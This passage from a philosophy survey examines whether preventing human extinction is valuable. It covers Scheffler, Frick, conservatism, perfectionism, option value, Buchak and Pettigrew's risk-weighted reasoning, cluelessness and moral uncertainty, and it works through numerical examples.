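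The critic also objected that the estimate leaves out animals. Tens of billions of farmed animals and between 10¹³ and 10²² wild ones are alive now. If their lives are mostly bad, a disaster that killed them along with us might benefit them more than it harmed us. Most people with person-affecting views also accept one half of the procreation asymmetry, that creating miserable beings is bad, so they ought to count the miserable animals still to be born. Lewis replied that farming may reduce the total number of animals by clearing wild habitat, so another 100 million years of wildlife without humans could be the worse outcome by the critic's own standard. He admitted that such estimates are so fragile that even their sign could be wrong. He said he aimed only to show that a popular view in population ethics does not eliminate the value of preventing extinction.

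He does show this for someone who counts only human beings alive today. But someone who also counts future animals has to forecast as far ahead as a total utilitarian, because the forecast must cover how our descendants would treat other creatures.

Elizabeth Finneron-Burns reached a similar position from contractualism in *What's wrong with human extinction?* (2017). On T. M. Scanlon's version of that theory, an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject, and the reasons for rejecting a principle must concern how it would affect some individual. People who never exist cannot object to their absence. The loss of civilisation or rational life is not a loss to any individual, so it is not a reason to reject a principle either. Present people can object to pain, early death and the distress of knowing that nobody will follow them. On this view, if everyone freely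 and contentedly chose to have no children, the resulting extinction would wrong nobody.

This account doesn't require a forecast of distant centuries, but it addresses a different question from the basic formula. Contractualism is a theory of what people owe one another, and it assigns no value to S. A contractualist could agree that the end of humanity would be a great loss and still deny that the last, childless generation had done anything wrong.

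### Projects that need successors

Finneron-Burns counts distress at the prospect of extinction as one harm among others. Samuel Scheffler thinks it reveals something about how we value things. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013) he asks how you would react on learning that the Earth will be destroyed thirty days after your own death, at the end of a normal life. He expects that many people would lose heart in much of what they do, even though the disaster would not shorten their lives by a day. A researcher looking for a cancer treatment that is decades away would have an obvious reason to stop. His argument has roughly this form:

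1. Many activities have the value they do for us only if people live after us and value similar things.
2. If humanity dies out soon, there will be no such people.
3. We have reason to protect what gives our activities their value.
4. So we have reason to make sure that later generations exist.

The philosopher James Lenman had earlier compared the dismay we feel at imminent extinction to that of a couple who planned on children and find that they cannot have any. Handfield considers the loss that Scheffler and Lenman describe the most powerful reason we have for prolonging the species. He represents the welfare of a generation i, in a history with n generations, as

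wᵢ(n) = pᵢ + sᵢ(n).

Here p stands for the "private" goods that a generation produces and enjoys itself, and s for the "shared" goods that it gains when later generations carry on its projects. Suppose the present generation has p = 5. If it is the last, s is 0 and its welfare is 5. If one more generation follows and continues its work, s might be 3 and its welfare 8.

But Handfield points out that the stars will eventually go out, so preventing extinction only postpones it. Lenman infers that, from an impersonal standpoint, it makes no obvious difference when the loss occurs, since some generation must suffer it. Handfield replies that, in every possible history, postponement would benefit the generation that would otherwise be last. It would take nothing from the new last generation, whose members would not otherwise have existed. So reasons of this kind always favour going on.

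They are also partial reasons, meaning that their strength depends on who you are. If people gave up philosophy next century, this would damage the projects of a philosopher starting out today far more than those of Plato, who has had over two thousand years of successors. Handfield grants that a benevolent outsider would want our projects to flourish too, but the reasons are strongest for the people whose projects they are, and so apply mainly to the last generations. For people alive now, extinction in fifty years would be a serious loss of this kind, but extinction in a million years would hardly be one. Scheffler's argument can therefore support strong efforts against near-term risks, but it gives little support to the huge values that longtermists assign to the distant future.

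It can also recommend survival when survival is bad. Suppose the next generation would be the last and would live in dreadful conditions, with p = −10. By having children, the present generation raises its own welfare from 5 to 8 and creates people whose welfare is −10. Handfield calls this a tragic conflict. He assumes only that it is better for a population not to exist if everyone in it would be wretched enough, which even optimistic theories of population accept.

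Handfield argues that the conflict is almost certain to come if the species lasts long enough. In about five billion years the Sun will swell into a red giant, and the Earth will be too hot for life well before that. Descendants who had moved to other stars would face the same trouble there, and in the end the universe will run out of usable energy. At some point every further generation can expect a miserable life, and impartial reasons will favour creating no more generations. This forecast comes from physics and doesn't require predicting what anyone will value. It isn't yet a reason against survival, because Handfield says that even after the worst plausible climate disaster or nuclear war, the species might outlast the hardship and flourish again. For the present, he says, we have to keep an open mind about later generations. The impartial side of his account therefore still needs the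 ordinary forecast of how well they would live.

On the partial side, future goals matter through s, which is positive only if later people carry on what we care about. Handfield thinks an alien species in a remote galaxy that happened to reproduce our art and science would add nothing to our welfare, because nothing would connect its achievements to ours. He requires our successors to be our cultural heirs, though not necessarily human. s can also be negative, because our lives may be worse if our descendants commit vicious injustices, or destroy the greatest works of earlier ages and replace them with kitsch. We could then have a partial reason to prefer extinction, even if those descendants would enjoy themselves.

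Handfield finds this case rather implausible, because values seldom change so sharply from one generation to the next. He adds that a generation whose practices we would find hateful might not count as our cultural descendants, in which case our culture would already have died out. This second point replaces a question about future values with one about cultural continuity, and anyone who needed to answer the first question will need to answer the second. His first point is more reassuring. Small changes in values can add up to a large one over a thousand years, but if our reasons for valuing survival are partial, only the next few generations matter much, so we would need to predict values over a much shorter period.

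### Humanity as something worth keeping

Scheffler also thinks we have reasons that do not depend on our attachments. In *Why Worry About Future Generations?* (2018), he argues that the value of humanity itself gives us reason to extend the chain of generations indefinitely, under conditions in which people can flourish. In a University of Oxford public lecture, *Conservatism, Temporal Bias, and Future Generations* (2015), he traced the reasons that do depend on our attachments to a disposition to preserve and sustain the things we already value. He called this disposition conservative and compared it with an idea of G. A. Cohen's.

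In *Rescuing conservatism*, Cohen (2011) defends conservatism, by which he means a bias towards keeping what has value, even when something of greater value could replace it. For example, a village might keep its old church even though it could build a slightly finer one in its place. Cohen distinguishes valuing a thing as the particular thing it is from valuing it because of its special relation to oneself. A visitor could value the church in the first way, and someone who was married there could value it in both ways.

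Johann Frick applies the idea to our species in *On the Survival of Humanity* (2017). His argument can be put in three steps:

1. Humanity has final value, which is to say that it is valuable for its own sake, because of its unique intellectual, emotional and ethical capacities.
2. To respond properly to something with final value, one must be disposed to ensure that it survives.
3. So we have a moral reason to ensure that humanity survives.

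Someone who accepts the argument can also accept that there is no reason to create happy people for their own sake. The view explains why many people want humanity to last a long time but have no wish to pack as many people as possible into any given century. Mogensen counts this as an attraction of the view.

Frick's argument still needs a forecast, since he allows that the reason to preserve humanity can be "outweighed or cancelled" if our descendants' lives would not be worth living. He wants humanity to survive in a flourishing state, not merely to "soldier on". But he needs to know only that future lives will meet a minimum standard, whereas Beckstead has to show that future centuries will be about as good as this one, or at least not far worse.

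Frick also has to say what should survive. Finneron-Burns (2024), in *'Humanity'*, observes that people who speak of humanity's value seem to mean something like a corporate body, which persists as its members change, and rarely mean all the human beings now living. They also often build some of their reasons for valuing humanity into their definition of it. If the capacities Frick lists are the source of humanity's value, it is natural to think that the survival of any successors who had them would be enough.

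A follower of Cohen would probably be more demanding. Mogensen imagines a future with no biological humans but with billions of minds running on computers, descended from scans of human brains and still psychologically much like us. A conservative, who will look for mental and physical similarity to present people, might count these minds as human, but would not count radically alien descendants, however admirable. So the conservative has to predict how much our descendants will differ from us, including in what they want. A conservative need not oppose every change, though. In *Cohen’s Conservatism and Human Enhancement* (2013), Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu use Cohen's remarks to build the best case they can against human enhancement technologies, and conclude that it falls short.

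Philosophers also disagree about why a conservative bias would be justified. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, grounds it in psychology, arguing that people become attached to the things that make up their lives, even things of fairly neutral value, and that breaking these attachments is painful. If he is right, the conservative reason to preserve humanity looks much like Scheffler's and Lenman's. People would have this reason because of their attachments, so it would seem to lose some of its force in a catastrophe so sudden that nobody felt the loss. Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, raises problems for two rival justifications and defends what he calls object-affecting conservatism. This justification starts from the valued object, so it has a better chance of yielding a reason that everyone shares.

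Mogensen thinks philosophers have overstated the conservative case for survival. He argues that "greedy" neutrality can cancel humanity's final value. He also has an argument that does not depend on population ethics, which draws on Cohen's view that only things valuable on the whole deserve conservation. Cohen would not preserve an unjust institution just because it was valuable in some respect. Mogensen argues that if humanity's future would contain so much suffering that a total utilitarian preferred extinction, that is strong evidence that humanity is not valuable on the whole. Conservatism would then not help defenders of survival in the cases where they need it, when total utilitarianism favors extinction.

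A conservative might reply that much of this suffering would be something humanity causes, not part of what humanity is, just as a painting is no less beautiful because its sale paid for a war. The reply is weaker for humanity than for paintings because Frick locates humanity's value partly in its ethical capacities, and people who farmed animals cruelly for millions of years would be showing how poor those capacities are. Even if the reply succeeds, the suffering would still count against survival.

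Mogensen also finds evidence against humanity in the past. Robert Nozick wrote in 1989 that after the Holocaust it would no longer be "a special tragedy" if humankind ended, because our species had lost its worthy status. The extinction of other species is a further problem for the conservative. Over the last 500 years, mammals, birds, reptiles and amphibians have gone extinct at rates at least as high as those of the five great mass extinctions, and the losses could match theirs in as little as three hundred years. New species may eventually evolve to fill the gaps, as tropical rainforests grew up after the asteroid that ended the age of the dinosaurs. But the conservative holds that particular valuable things should not be traded for replacements, so new species would do little to make up for the loss.

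These arguments weaken the conservative case but don't refute it. Most people who value the Grand Canyon don't first ask about its effects, and many would extend the same attitude to humanity despite its crimes. Handfield accepts that conservative reasons may exist but notes that Cohen himself allows other reasons to outweigh them. Conservative reasons also don't grow stronger with time, whereas reasons for stopping will become very strong once conditions are permanently grim.

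Handfield also denies that it is good in itself for a species to last a long time. He compares a population the size of New York's, which soon dies out, with a much smaller one, the size of Swindon's, which lasts far longer. Every life in one population is matched by an equally good life in the other. He sees no reason to prefer the longer history. A conservative can agree, because the conservative objection to extinction is that it would destroy something valuable, not that it would make humanity's history too short.

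### Debts to the past

In *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past* (2020), Patrick Kaczmarek and Simon Beard argue that we owe it to people in the past to prevent extinction. Many of those people gave up a great deal so that later generations could live better and humanity could have a long future. On their view, these sacrifices will be worthwhile only if future generations exist and have lives worth living. If we let humanity die out, we make the sacrifices pointless, and so we wrong the people who made them.

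The condition that future lives be worth living requires the same minimum forecast that Frick needs. Continuity of purpose may matter as well. A soldier who died to preserve a kingdom, or a missionary who died to spread a faith, did not do so simply to make somebody happy a thousand years later. If a sacrifice is redeemed by the success of its actual purpose, we would have to predict whether future people will still care about that purpose, and in some cases we might hope that they won't. In a 2022 reply, Finneron-Burns made the related objection that it is unclear what realising the benefits of a sacrifice involves. She also objected that the argument assumes, without support, that coming into existence can benefit a person.

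Handfield treats the redemption of past sacrifices as another shared good, which benefits earlier generations as well as the one that acts. This makes it easier to see that what we owe them may shrink, because people now alive already enjoy much of what earlier generations gave up their comfort or their lives to provide, and each further generation presumably adds less to the vindication of those sacrifices. In *Unfinished Business*, Jonathan Knutzen defends a related idea, developing the philosopher Jonathan Bennett's suggestion that early extinction would be regrettable because it would leave important human undertakings incomplete. This gives a reason for survival only as long as those undertakings remain open and later people might want to pursue them.

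Appeals to the wrongs we might do also have a drawback, since they could support extinction. Mogensen suggests that justice may be valuable only as the absence of injustice, much as health might be only the absence of disease. There will certainly be more injustices if people continue to be born, and there would be none in an empty world. Someone who held this view could therefore conclude, without a detailed forecast, that justice is a reason in favour of extinction. Mogensen does not claim that this reason would be decisive, and he notes that philosophers have written almost nothing about how to add up justice and injustice across a whole history.

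### Weighing the extra value

Frick, Scheffler, and Kaczmarek and Beard all say that survival has some value beyond the welfare of future people, but they make an exception for futures in which people's lives are bad. Fanciullo (2024), in *Why prevent human extinction?*, argues that they have no principled way to say where this exception begins. He thinks they would agree that survival is better than extinction if all future lives are barely worth living, and worse if all of them are barely not worth living. He then imagines moving from the first future to the second by changing one life at a time, so that at some step survival must stop being better than extinction.

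It helps to put numbers on this. Suppose there will be a million future lives, each worth either +1 or −1, and let V be the extra value of humanity's survival. If k of the lives are bad, survival is better than extinction when

V + 1,000,000 − 2k > 0.

Without V, survival is better as long as fewer than 500,000 lives are bad. Suppose V matters only if total welfare is not negative, as some of these philosophers' remarks suggest. V would then make survival better than extinction with 500,000 bad lives but not with 500,001. Humanity's final value would hardly ever change the verdict, which is odd for something supposed to be so important. Suppose instead that V is 200,000. Survival is then better until 600,000 lives are bad. But the idea that humanity is valuable for its own sake gives no reason to set V at 200,000 rather than 20,000 or 400,000.

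Defenders of extra value could answer that some of these futures are only imprecisely equal to extinction. Parfit illustrated imprecise equality with Einstein and Bach. Neither was the greater genius, but they were not exactly equal, because one more paper by Einstein would not have made him the greater. Human survival and human welfare may be similarly hard to compare. Fanciullo admits that this answer is coherent and that he finds it hard to judge futures in which total welfare is just below zero. But a future in which every life is bad is supposed to be definitely worse than extinction, so imprecise equality must give way to being worse at some step. The only principled choice he can find is the step at which the last good life disappears, and he does not believe that one good life among countless bad ones could make so much difference.

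He concedes that the line may exist even if nobody can find it, and that he has not shown these views to be false. He thinks we should be suspicious of them because a view that counts only welfare gives a clear answer in every case.

That advantage is smaller than it looks. The same kind of question arises whenever two things matter, for example how much agony it takes to outweigh a great friendship, and few people conclude that one of the two has no value. Even someone who counts only welfare must answer such questions before calling a life barely worth living. Still, the challenge matters in practice if future lives will be mostly bad, because a defender of survival then has to say how large V is, and better forecasting won't settle that. If future lives will be mostly good, welfare and the extra value both favour survival.

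### Achievement

Perfectionists value excellence in pursuits such as art, science, politics and sport. Thomas Hurka has worked out the theory in most detail. In his narrow version, the good consists in realising the capacities central to human nature to a high degree. This good is separate from well-being. Mogensen suggests that Achilles is choosing between excellence and well-being when he weighs a short and glorious life at Troy against a long and contented one at home.

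Perfectionism depends more directly than any other view in this section on what future people pursue. A hedonist would value a population that lived in comfort, amused itself and attempted nothing difficult, but a perfectionist would see little value in it. The same is true of the contented grass-counters of the previous section if counting grass exercises no great human capacity. Philosophers and novelists have long feared a future in which people give up striving in exchange for safety and ease. A perfectionist would consider that future a real loss even if everyone in it was happy.

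How great a loss extinction would be depends on how we combine achievements. Hurka's narrow good seems to have no negative counterpart, since nobody can develop a capacity to less than zero. If we simply add up achievement, survival can never make the total smaller, and a perfectionist can know this without a forecast. But Hurka finds addition less plausible for excellence than for welfare. In his example, many other boxers would have been proud to perform as well as Muhammad Ali did in his last fights, against Larry Holmes and Trevor Berbick, yet those fights seem to make Ali's career worse.

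If averages matter, later generations can lower the value of human history by achieving less than earlier ones. Hurka also suggests that the first climb of a mountain or proof of a theorem is worth the most, and that the value of repetitions declines towards zero. The average must eventually fall unless there is a very large supply of new things to achieve. Mogensen concludes that, under perfectionism, a shorter history with greater achievements may be better than a longer one in which achievement declines.

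In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit wrote that what matters most for perfectionists would be the highest achievements, and that these would come in future centuries. If only the highest achievement counts, survival can't make history worse by this measure, whatever later people do, but it adds value only if they surpass earlier achievements. Mogensen wonders whether anyone will surpass Shakespeare or Bach. Handfield points out that once a civilisation has reached a peak it will never exceed, this version of perfectionism gives it no further reason to continue. He expects physical limits to eventually bring this about, although people living before then may never be sure that the peak is behind them.

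Over very long periods, it also becomes unclear what perfectionists should measure. In H. G. Wells's *The Time Machine*, the traveller reaches the year 802,701 and meets the Eloi, small and childlike descendants of humans who had made their lives too easy. If evolution has removed the higher faculties from the Eloi's nature, their lack of science or art is not a failure to realise that nature. Narrow perfectionism then seems to imply that nothing regrettable has happened to them, which Mogensen finds hard to believe and contrary to the spirit of the theory. A perfectionist could avoid this implication by judging our descendants by present human nature, but that would count against successors who had developed capacities we lack.

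## Can we decide without a forecast?

Even if we cannot predict the value of the future, we still have to choose how much to spend on protecting it. Philosophers have proposed rules for choosing under this kind of uncertainty, and some seem to make a forecast unnecessary. For example, we might leave the decision to better-informed descendants or choose the most cautious option.

### Leaving the decision to our descendants

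Extinction is irreversible, whereas survivors could always end or shrink their civilisation later. Survival therefore has option value, the value of leaving a decision open so that better-informed people can make it. Bostrom relied on this idea in 2013 when he argued that, because we are profoundly unsure of our ultimate aims, we should preserve our ability to recognise value and to steer the future towards it.

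Option value can reverse a pessimistic verdict. Suppose again that survival leads to a future worth +100 with probability 0.7 and to one worth −300 with probability 0.3, so that S is −20, and let extinction be worth zero. Now suppose that people heading for the bad future would notice in time and stop, with probability q, leaving a value of zero. Then

S = 70 − 90 × (1 − q),

which is positive if q is more than 2/9, or about 22%. But q is itself a prediction about what people on the way to a bad future will want, and what they will be able to do.

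Brauner and Grosse-Holz work out what such people would need. They consider a less drastic choice than ending civilisation, namely the choice not to settle space. To make it for moral reasons, future agents would need:

- good enough values, judged by our reflected preferences;
- a good enough understanding of what settling space would be like;
- enough unselfishness to act on their moral conclusions, perhaps against strong economic incentives;
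- enough coordination to prevent any single group from starting on its own.

Future agents could judge the matter better than we do by surpassing us in just one of these respects. But they would have to pass a threshold in all of them to hold back from settling space, so a little progress would not help. Their values need not match ours exactly. If we cared about only one thing and they gave it a third of their concern, they might still secure more of it than we could, because they would know much more.

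The main objection is that agents who meet these conditions are unlikely to be in control in the worst futures. Brauner and Grosse-Holz illustrate this with made-up probabilities. They suppose that the future is equally likely to be controlled by good agents, who share the preferences we would have on reflection, or by indifferent ones. They also suppose that, on reflection, we are equally likely to conclude that preventing suffering matters far more than creating happiness or that both matter.

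| Who controls the future | Suffering matters far more | Both matter |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent agents | −100 | −5 |
| Good agents, without the option | −10 | 100 |
| Good agents, with the option | 0 | 100 |

The option raises the average over the four cases by 2.5 units, from −3.75 to −1.25. The gain is small because only good agents use the option, and they would have done little harm without it. If indifferent agents also stopped whenever the future was bad, the average would rise by 28.75 units, to 25.

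In Brauner and Grosse-Holz's model, option value came to 0.07 when the 90% confidence interval for the value of the future ran from −0.9 to 0.9, in arbitrary units. They call this effect "probably fairly moderate". If the future's value follows a bell curve centred on zero with the same interval, successors who stopped every bad future would add about 0.22, roughly three times as much. The model's estimate depends on assumptions about our successors' motives, so it can't reassure anyone who doubts those motives.

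Rozendal, in *Extinction risk reduction has little option value*, reaches a similar conclusion by asking when any asset has option value. It helps if we may need the asset later and could not replace it, but we must also be able to make a better-informed choice later. Civilisation roughly meets the first two conditions, although another intelligent species might evolve while the Earth remains habitable. Rozendal argues that only descendants who were both able and motivated to change course could make such a choice, and they would probably have a good future anyway. A small altruistic group that could end humanity but could not improve its prospects in any gentler way might be an exception. However, if small groups had that power, they could also destroy a very good future.

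*The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* quotes several writers who share this worry. Lukas Gloor expects most future suffering to come from events that pass a point of no return, and little from decisions made after years of careful thought. Anthony DiGiovanni adds that groups who settled distant stars before reflecting together might be too far apart to coordinate afterwards. One commenter is wary even of futures shaped by careful reflection, since thoughtful humans might endorse harsh retribution or accept a risk of enormous suffering for the sake of enormous happiness.

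Gloor gives option value some weight because our descendants will know more about the world and may discover considerations that change how we should think about suffering. How much weight it deserves depends on what we are unsure about. Someone who trusts future people's altruism but doesn't know how much suffering matters has a good reason to let them decide. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think deferring to future people has no option value if we doubt their altruism.

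The option value argument therefore depends on a forecast of our descendants' motives and can't replace one. We have to predict that they will try to find out which aims are best, care about the answer and still be in control when they find it. This forecast can be less detailed than the one Beckstead's argument requires, because we don't have to predict which aims they will think best.

### Playing safe

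A cautious person might try to avoid the worst outcomes without estimating how likely they are. The most developed theory of caution in this debate doesn't work that way. The philosopher Lara Buchak defends risk-weighted expected utility, which allows a rational person to give bad outcomes more weight than their probability alone would justify. Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others’ risk attitudes and the long-run future*, explains the calculation. We start from the worst outcome and add each possible improvement on it, weighted by a function r of the probability of doing at least that well. For a gamble with a bad outcome b and a good outcome g, where p is the probability of g, the value is

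b + r(p) × (g − b).

If r(p) = p, this is the ordinary expected value. If r(p) = p², good outcomes count for less, because squaring a fraction makes it smaller. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, points out that most people would allow someone to choose a certain 30 units of a good over an even chance of 100 units or nothing. The gamble has an expected value of 50, but with squared probabilities it is worth 25, less than the certain 30.

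Suppose survival is worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −10 with probability 0.3, while extinction is worth 0. The expected value of survival is 7 − 3 = 4. With r(p) = p², it is

−10 + 0.49 × 20 = −0.2,

so the cautious person prefers extinction. That person needs a more favourable forecast than someone who goes by expected value. Survival now has to turn out well with a probability above 0.707, instead of 0.5. With a probability of 0.71 its value would be about +0.08, so a forecaster who was wrong by one percentage point could get the sign wrong.

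Pettigrew applies this kind of reasoning to a donor who accepts the longtermist's aims. The donor could give to the Happy Future Fund, which lowers the risk of extinction by 1 in 100,000, or to the Quiet End Foundation, which works for a peaceful, painless end to humanity and raises the risk by the same amount. He models four possible futures and measures their value in years of extraordinarily happy human life.

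| Future | Probability | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 1 in 100,000 | 10¹⁹ |
| Long and mediocre, or shorter and happy | About 99% | 10¹¹ |
| Extinction within a century | 1 in 100 | 10⁴ |
| Long and miserable | 1 in 10 million | −10¹⁹ |

By expected value, a gift to the Happy Future Fund is worth about a billion happy years. Squaring the probabilities makes extinction preferable to survival. The weight of the long happy future falls from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻¹⁰, while the weight of the long miserable one doubles to about 2 × 10⁻⁷. These futures then contribute about 10⁹ and −2 × 10¹², and the 10¹¹ from the mediocre future is too small to offset the loss. Mogensen calculates that much milder caution is enough, since any r that raises probabilities to a power greater than about 1.38 gives the same result in this model.

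Pettigrew does not conclude that we should hasten extinction. He expects many readers to take the result as a reason to reject the longtermist's theory of value or consequentialist ethics, and he is agnostic himself. His narrower claim is that even if the future is probably good, that is not enough to determine what a longtermist should do.

Pettigrew suggests two possible reasons for a donor to be cautious on humanity's behalf. The donor might be risk-averse and apply the same attitude to moral choices as to personal ones. Or morality might require the donor to follow the risk attitudes of the people the decision affects, perhaps giving extra weight to the cautious ones. Buchak defends a principle of the second kind. She thinks that if we don't know someone's attitude to risk, we should choose for them as though they had the most cautious reasonable attitude. She sets the limit of reasonable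 caution at caring about five times as much about the worse half of outcomes as about the better half. Squaring probabilities amounts to caring three times as much, which is well within her limit.

Mogensen replies that we can't apply Buchak's principle when our choice affects who will exist. A person who would exist in only some outcomes has no level of welfare in the others, so we can't calculate what the gamble is worth to her. We could instead apply one cautious attitude to everyone's total welfare. But Mogensen describes two gambles that always produce the same total, although everyone affected prefers the same one. If we looked only at totals, we would be indifferent between the gambles, which doesn't respect the attitudes of the people affected.

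Kowalczyk and Venkatesh's reply to Pettigrew, *Risk, non-identity, and extinction*, appeared alongside his paper in a 2024 issue of *The Monist*. They point out that our choices can affect future people's attitudes to risk as well as who they are. In one example, a couple's child will have an even chance of a very happy or a very unhappy life wherever the couple live. The child would become risk-averse if raised in a quiet suburb and risk-seeking if raised in the busy city centre. If the couple judge each home by the attitude of the child who would grow up there, they should choose the city, even if every possible life would go slightly worse there. It is hard to believe that respect for the child requires that choice.

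These objections still allow people to be cautious on their own account, but Kowalczyk and Venkatesh argue that even cautious people should not work for extinction. If they mainly fear a long miserable future, it would be better to shift some of its probability to a happy or middling future than to extinction. They could do this by working against permanent totalitarianism, for example. Trying to hasten extinction might even make the feared future more likely. Voluntary extinction would require everyone to go without children, which many people want, so the realistic means would probably be violent or destructive. If those means failed to kill everyone, the survivors could be left in a much worse world. This argument offers cautious people a better option than working for extinction, but it doesn't show that survival is worth the risk.

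Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also find a conflict between risk aversion and option value. Suppose there is a 70% chance that all civilisations become utopias, worth 100 per planet, and a 30% chance that they all become dystopias, worth −100. Squaring the probabilities gives a civilisation on one planet a value of −2, so a cautious humanity would choose to die out. But it might have a reason to wait, because there is an even chance that future technology would allow it to prevent civilisation from arising on a second planet. The gamble on that second planet is worth −2 if humanity dies out now and −15.5 if it waits. Waiting halves the chance of a utopia there from 70% to 35%, which reduces its weight from 49% to about 12%, while the weight of a dystopia falls only from 51% to about 28%. A person who considers these gambles too dangerous would therefore refuse a chance to prevent one.

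Mogensen questions whether extinction is the safe choice. Pettigrew's model gives extinction one certain value because it counts only human welfare. But after humans died out, the fate of animals and of any civilisation that replaced ours would still be uncertain. There may also be a great deal of welfare elsewhere in the universe that our choice doesn't affect. If we don't know how much there is, the total amount of welfare is uncertain whether or not humanity survives.

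Suppose, in the earlier example, that the rest of the universe is worth −100, 0 or +100, with probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, whatever happens to us. With squared probabilities, a universe without humanity now has a value of −32. Adding our gamble on survival raises this to about −29.8, so the cautious person prefers survival after all. Mogensen gets a similar result from Pettigrew's model when he adds background values of up to 10²⁵ in either direction. Survival remains preferable even if r raises probabilities to the 21st power. But he calls his assumptions about the background "very crude", and anyone who relies on this reply needs views about life in other galaxies instead of knowledge of humanity's future.

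People who use ordinary expected utility theory may face the issue too. Mogensen explains that if a gamble can have infinitely many possible outcomes, natural extensions of the theory's axioms require utility to have an upper and a lower limit. Total welfare has no limits, so a rational person's utility can't always rise in proportion to it. One natural possibility is an S-shaped curve, on which a person avoids risks when the world as a whole is very good and seeks them when it is very bad. The curve would be nearly straight for small decisions, but might not be for a decision about human survival.

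### Having no idea

Buchak and Pettigrew assume that we can assign a definite probability to each possible future. Many people would say they have no idea whether the distant future will be good or bad, even on average. Philosophers call this cluelessness, and Greaves's 2016 paper of that title is a standard reference.

*Axiological Cluelessness* describes an extreme form of cluelessness, in which we know nothing at all about the value of the world thousands or millions of years from now. The preprint's case for taking this possibility seriously is based partly on the poor record of long-range forecasts and partly on an argument by Karl Popper. Popper held that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history and that nobody can predict this growth, since anyone who knew a future discovery today would already have made it. That seems right about the content of discoveries, but it proves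 less about value, because we can expect future people to dislike pain even if we can't predict what they will discover in physics.

If we know nothing about the far future, then according to the preprint we should consider a good future and an equally bad one equally likely. The expected value of the future then falls from 10²⁸ or more to zero. Preventing extinction is still worth roughly the number of lives the catastrophe would take, multiplied by the reduction in risk, but that makes it less cost-effective than some global health charities. Someone who finds this absurd can either claim to know at least a little about the far future or reject the principle that ignorance calls for equal probabilities.

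The principle is questionable because its results depend on how we divide up the possibilities. If we divide futures into good and bad, each gets a probability of one half, but if we divide them into splendid, decent and miserable, each gets a third, so futures worth having get two thirds. Even if good and bad futures were equally likely, the expected value wouldn't have to be zero. An even chance of +100 or −50, for example, has an expected value of +25. The preprint's argument also requires good futures to be as good as bad ones are bad, and complete ignorance hardly seems to support that either.

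The conclusion that the future's expected value is zero is also sensitive to small changes in probability. Suppose the future is worth either +10²⁸ or −10²⁸. If the good outcome is 51% likely, the expected value is 2 × 10²⁶, which is still astronomical. If it is 49% likely, the expected value is just as large but negative. An expected value of zero therefore requires a very precise balance between the good and bad outcomes, which is an odd thing to assume while claiming to know nothing about them.

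Imprecise probabilities may describe ignorance better. Suppose our evidence doesn't support any single probability p for a good future but only a range from 0.4 to 0.8. If a good future is worth +10 and a bad one −10, then

S = 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10,

which runs from −2 to +6. Survival is better than extinction on some of the probabilities we find reasonable and worse on others. If we prefer one option only when it is better on all of them, we have no preference here. Evidence that raised the bottom of the range above 0.5 would settle the matter.

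Having no preference is different from finding two options equally good. If survival and extinction were exactly equal, any extra benefit of survival would decide between them. But if we add 1 unit to the value of survival in the example, the range becomes −1 to +7, so survival could still be better or worse than extinction. Counting the billions of lives that a catastrophe would cut short may also shift the range only slightly if the far future is very large. To decide by those lives alone, we would need a separate reason for ignoring whatever we can't estimate.

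Unawareness makes things worse, because some of the possibilities that matter may never have occurred to us. Brauner and Grosse-Holz note that people in the past who guessed at the value of the future might not have known that there was a universe to settle. DiGiovanni took up this problem in 2025, in work that includes an essay titled *Why existing approaches to cause prioritization are not robust to unawareness*. In the original gamble, with p at 0.7, survival was worth +4. Suppose we reserve a probability of 0.2 for futures we haven't imagined, and can say only that their average value lies between −50 and +50. The value of survival is then

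0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × (−50 to +50),

which runs from −6.8 to +13.2. A careful forecast of the futures we know about has not determined the sign.

One reply is that the same reasoning applies to health charities. Saving a child's life also changes who is born later and what they do, with effects that nobody can trace. If unknown long-run effects leave us clueless about preventing extinction, they may leave us clueless about the charity too, which would undermine the preprint's comparison between them. This reply shows that longtermists aren't the only ones who face the problem of cluelessness, but it doesn't restore their argument.

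A longtermist could reply instead that we are less ignorant than these examples suggest. We know something about how people pursue their aims, and this may be enough to keep the value of survival above zero across the whole range. That reply could succeed, but it relies on a forecast. A third response is to adopt a stricter rule, such as judging each option by the least favourable probability in the range. With p at 0.4, survival is worth −2, so extinction is the better option under this rule. We then don't have to choose a single probability, but the result depends on where the range begins, which is also a judgement about the future.

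### Spreading belief over moral theories

In the examples so far, we knew how good each future would be but not which one would happen. Most people are also unsure which moral theory is right. Many of the philosophers who think this uncertainty should affect our decisions favour treating it like any other. They multiply an outcome's value on each theory by their confidence in that theory and add up the results.

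Consider again the trillion future lives with a net welfare of +2 each. For a total utilitarian each life adds 2, and for a critical-level utilitarian with a level of 3 it subtracts 1. Someone with 45% confidence in the total view and 55% in the critical-level view would value each life at

0.45 × 2 + 0.55 × (−1) = +0.35.

Survival is therefore good in expectation, even though this person thinks the theory that implies it is bad is more likely. Mogensen notes that such a person acts much like someone who is certain of a critical-level view with a lower critical level, in this case 0.55 × 3 = 1.65. Their uncertainty lowers the standard that future lives must meet, but they still need a forecast of whether those lives will meet it.

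The calculation assumes that a unit of value is the same size on both theories. Where theories have no common unit, MacAskill and his colleagues propose rescaling them so that each theory's influence is proportional to our confidence in it. They also recommend doing this separately for each choice. When there are only two options, the difference in value between them is then the same size on every theory, and the calculation becomes a vote weighted by confidence. Survival gets 45% of the vote and extinction 55%, so the same person with the same forecast would favour extinction.

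How we compare theories also affects how much influence a theory gains when the population is large. Adding a life to a very large population hardly changes the average, but it changes the critical-level total as much as it would in a small one. Hilary Greaves and Toby Ord argued in 2017 that critical-level views therefore outweigh average utilitarianism when the background population is very large, even if we have little confidence in them. Mogensen replies that this can't happen in a choice between two options if we rescale the theories for each choice.

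He also argues that uncertainty between theories tends to favour pessimism. Some philosophers think inequality is bad in itself and others think it is neutral, but he knows of no plausible view on which it is good. Some views that add up the value of separate lives set a critical level above zero, but he knows of no plausible one that sets it below zero. Someone who averages over these views will therefore count inequality against survival to some extent and set a positive critical level. Average utilitarianism could have the opposite effect, since it can favour adding slightly bad lives to a population that is worse off on average.

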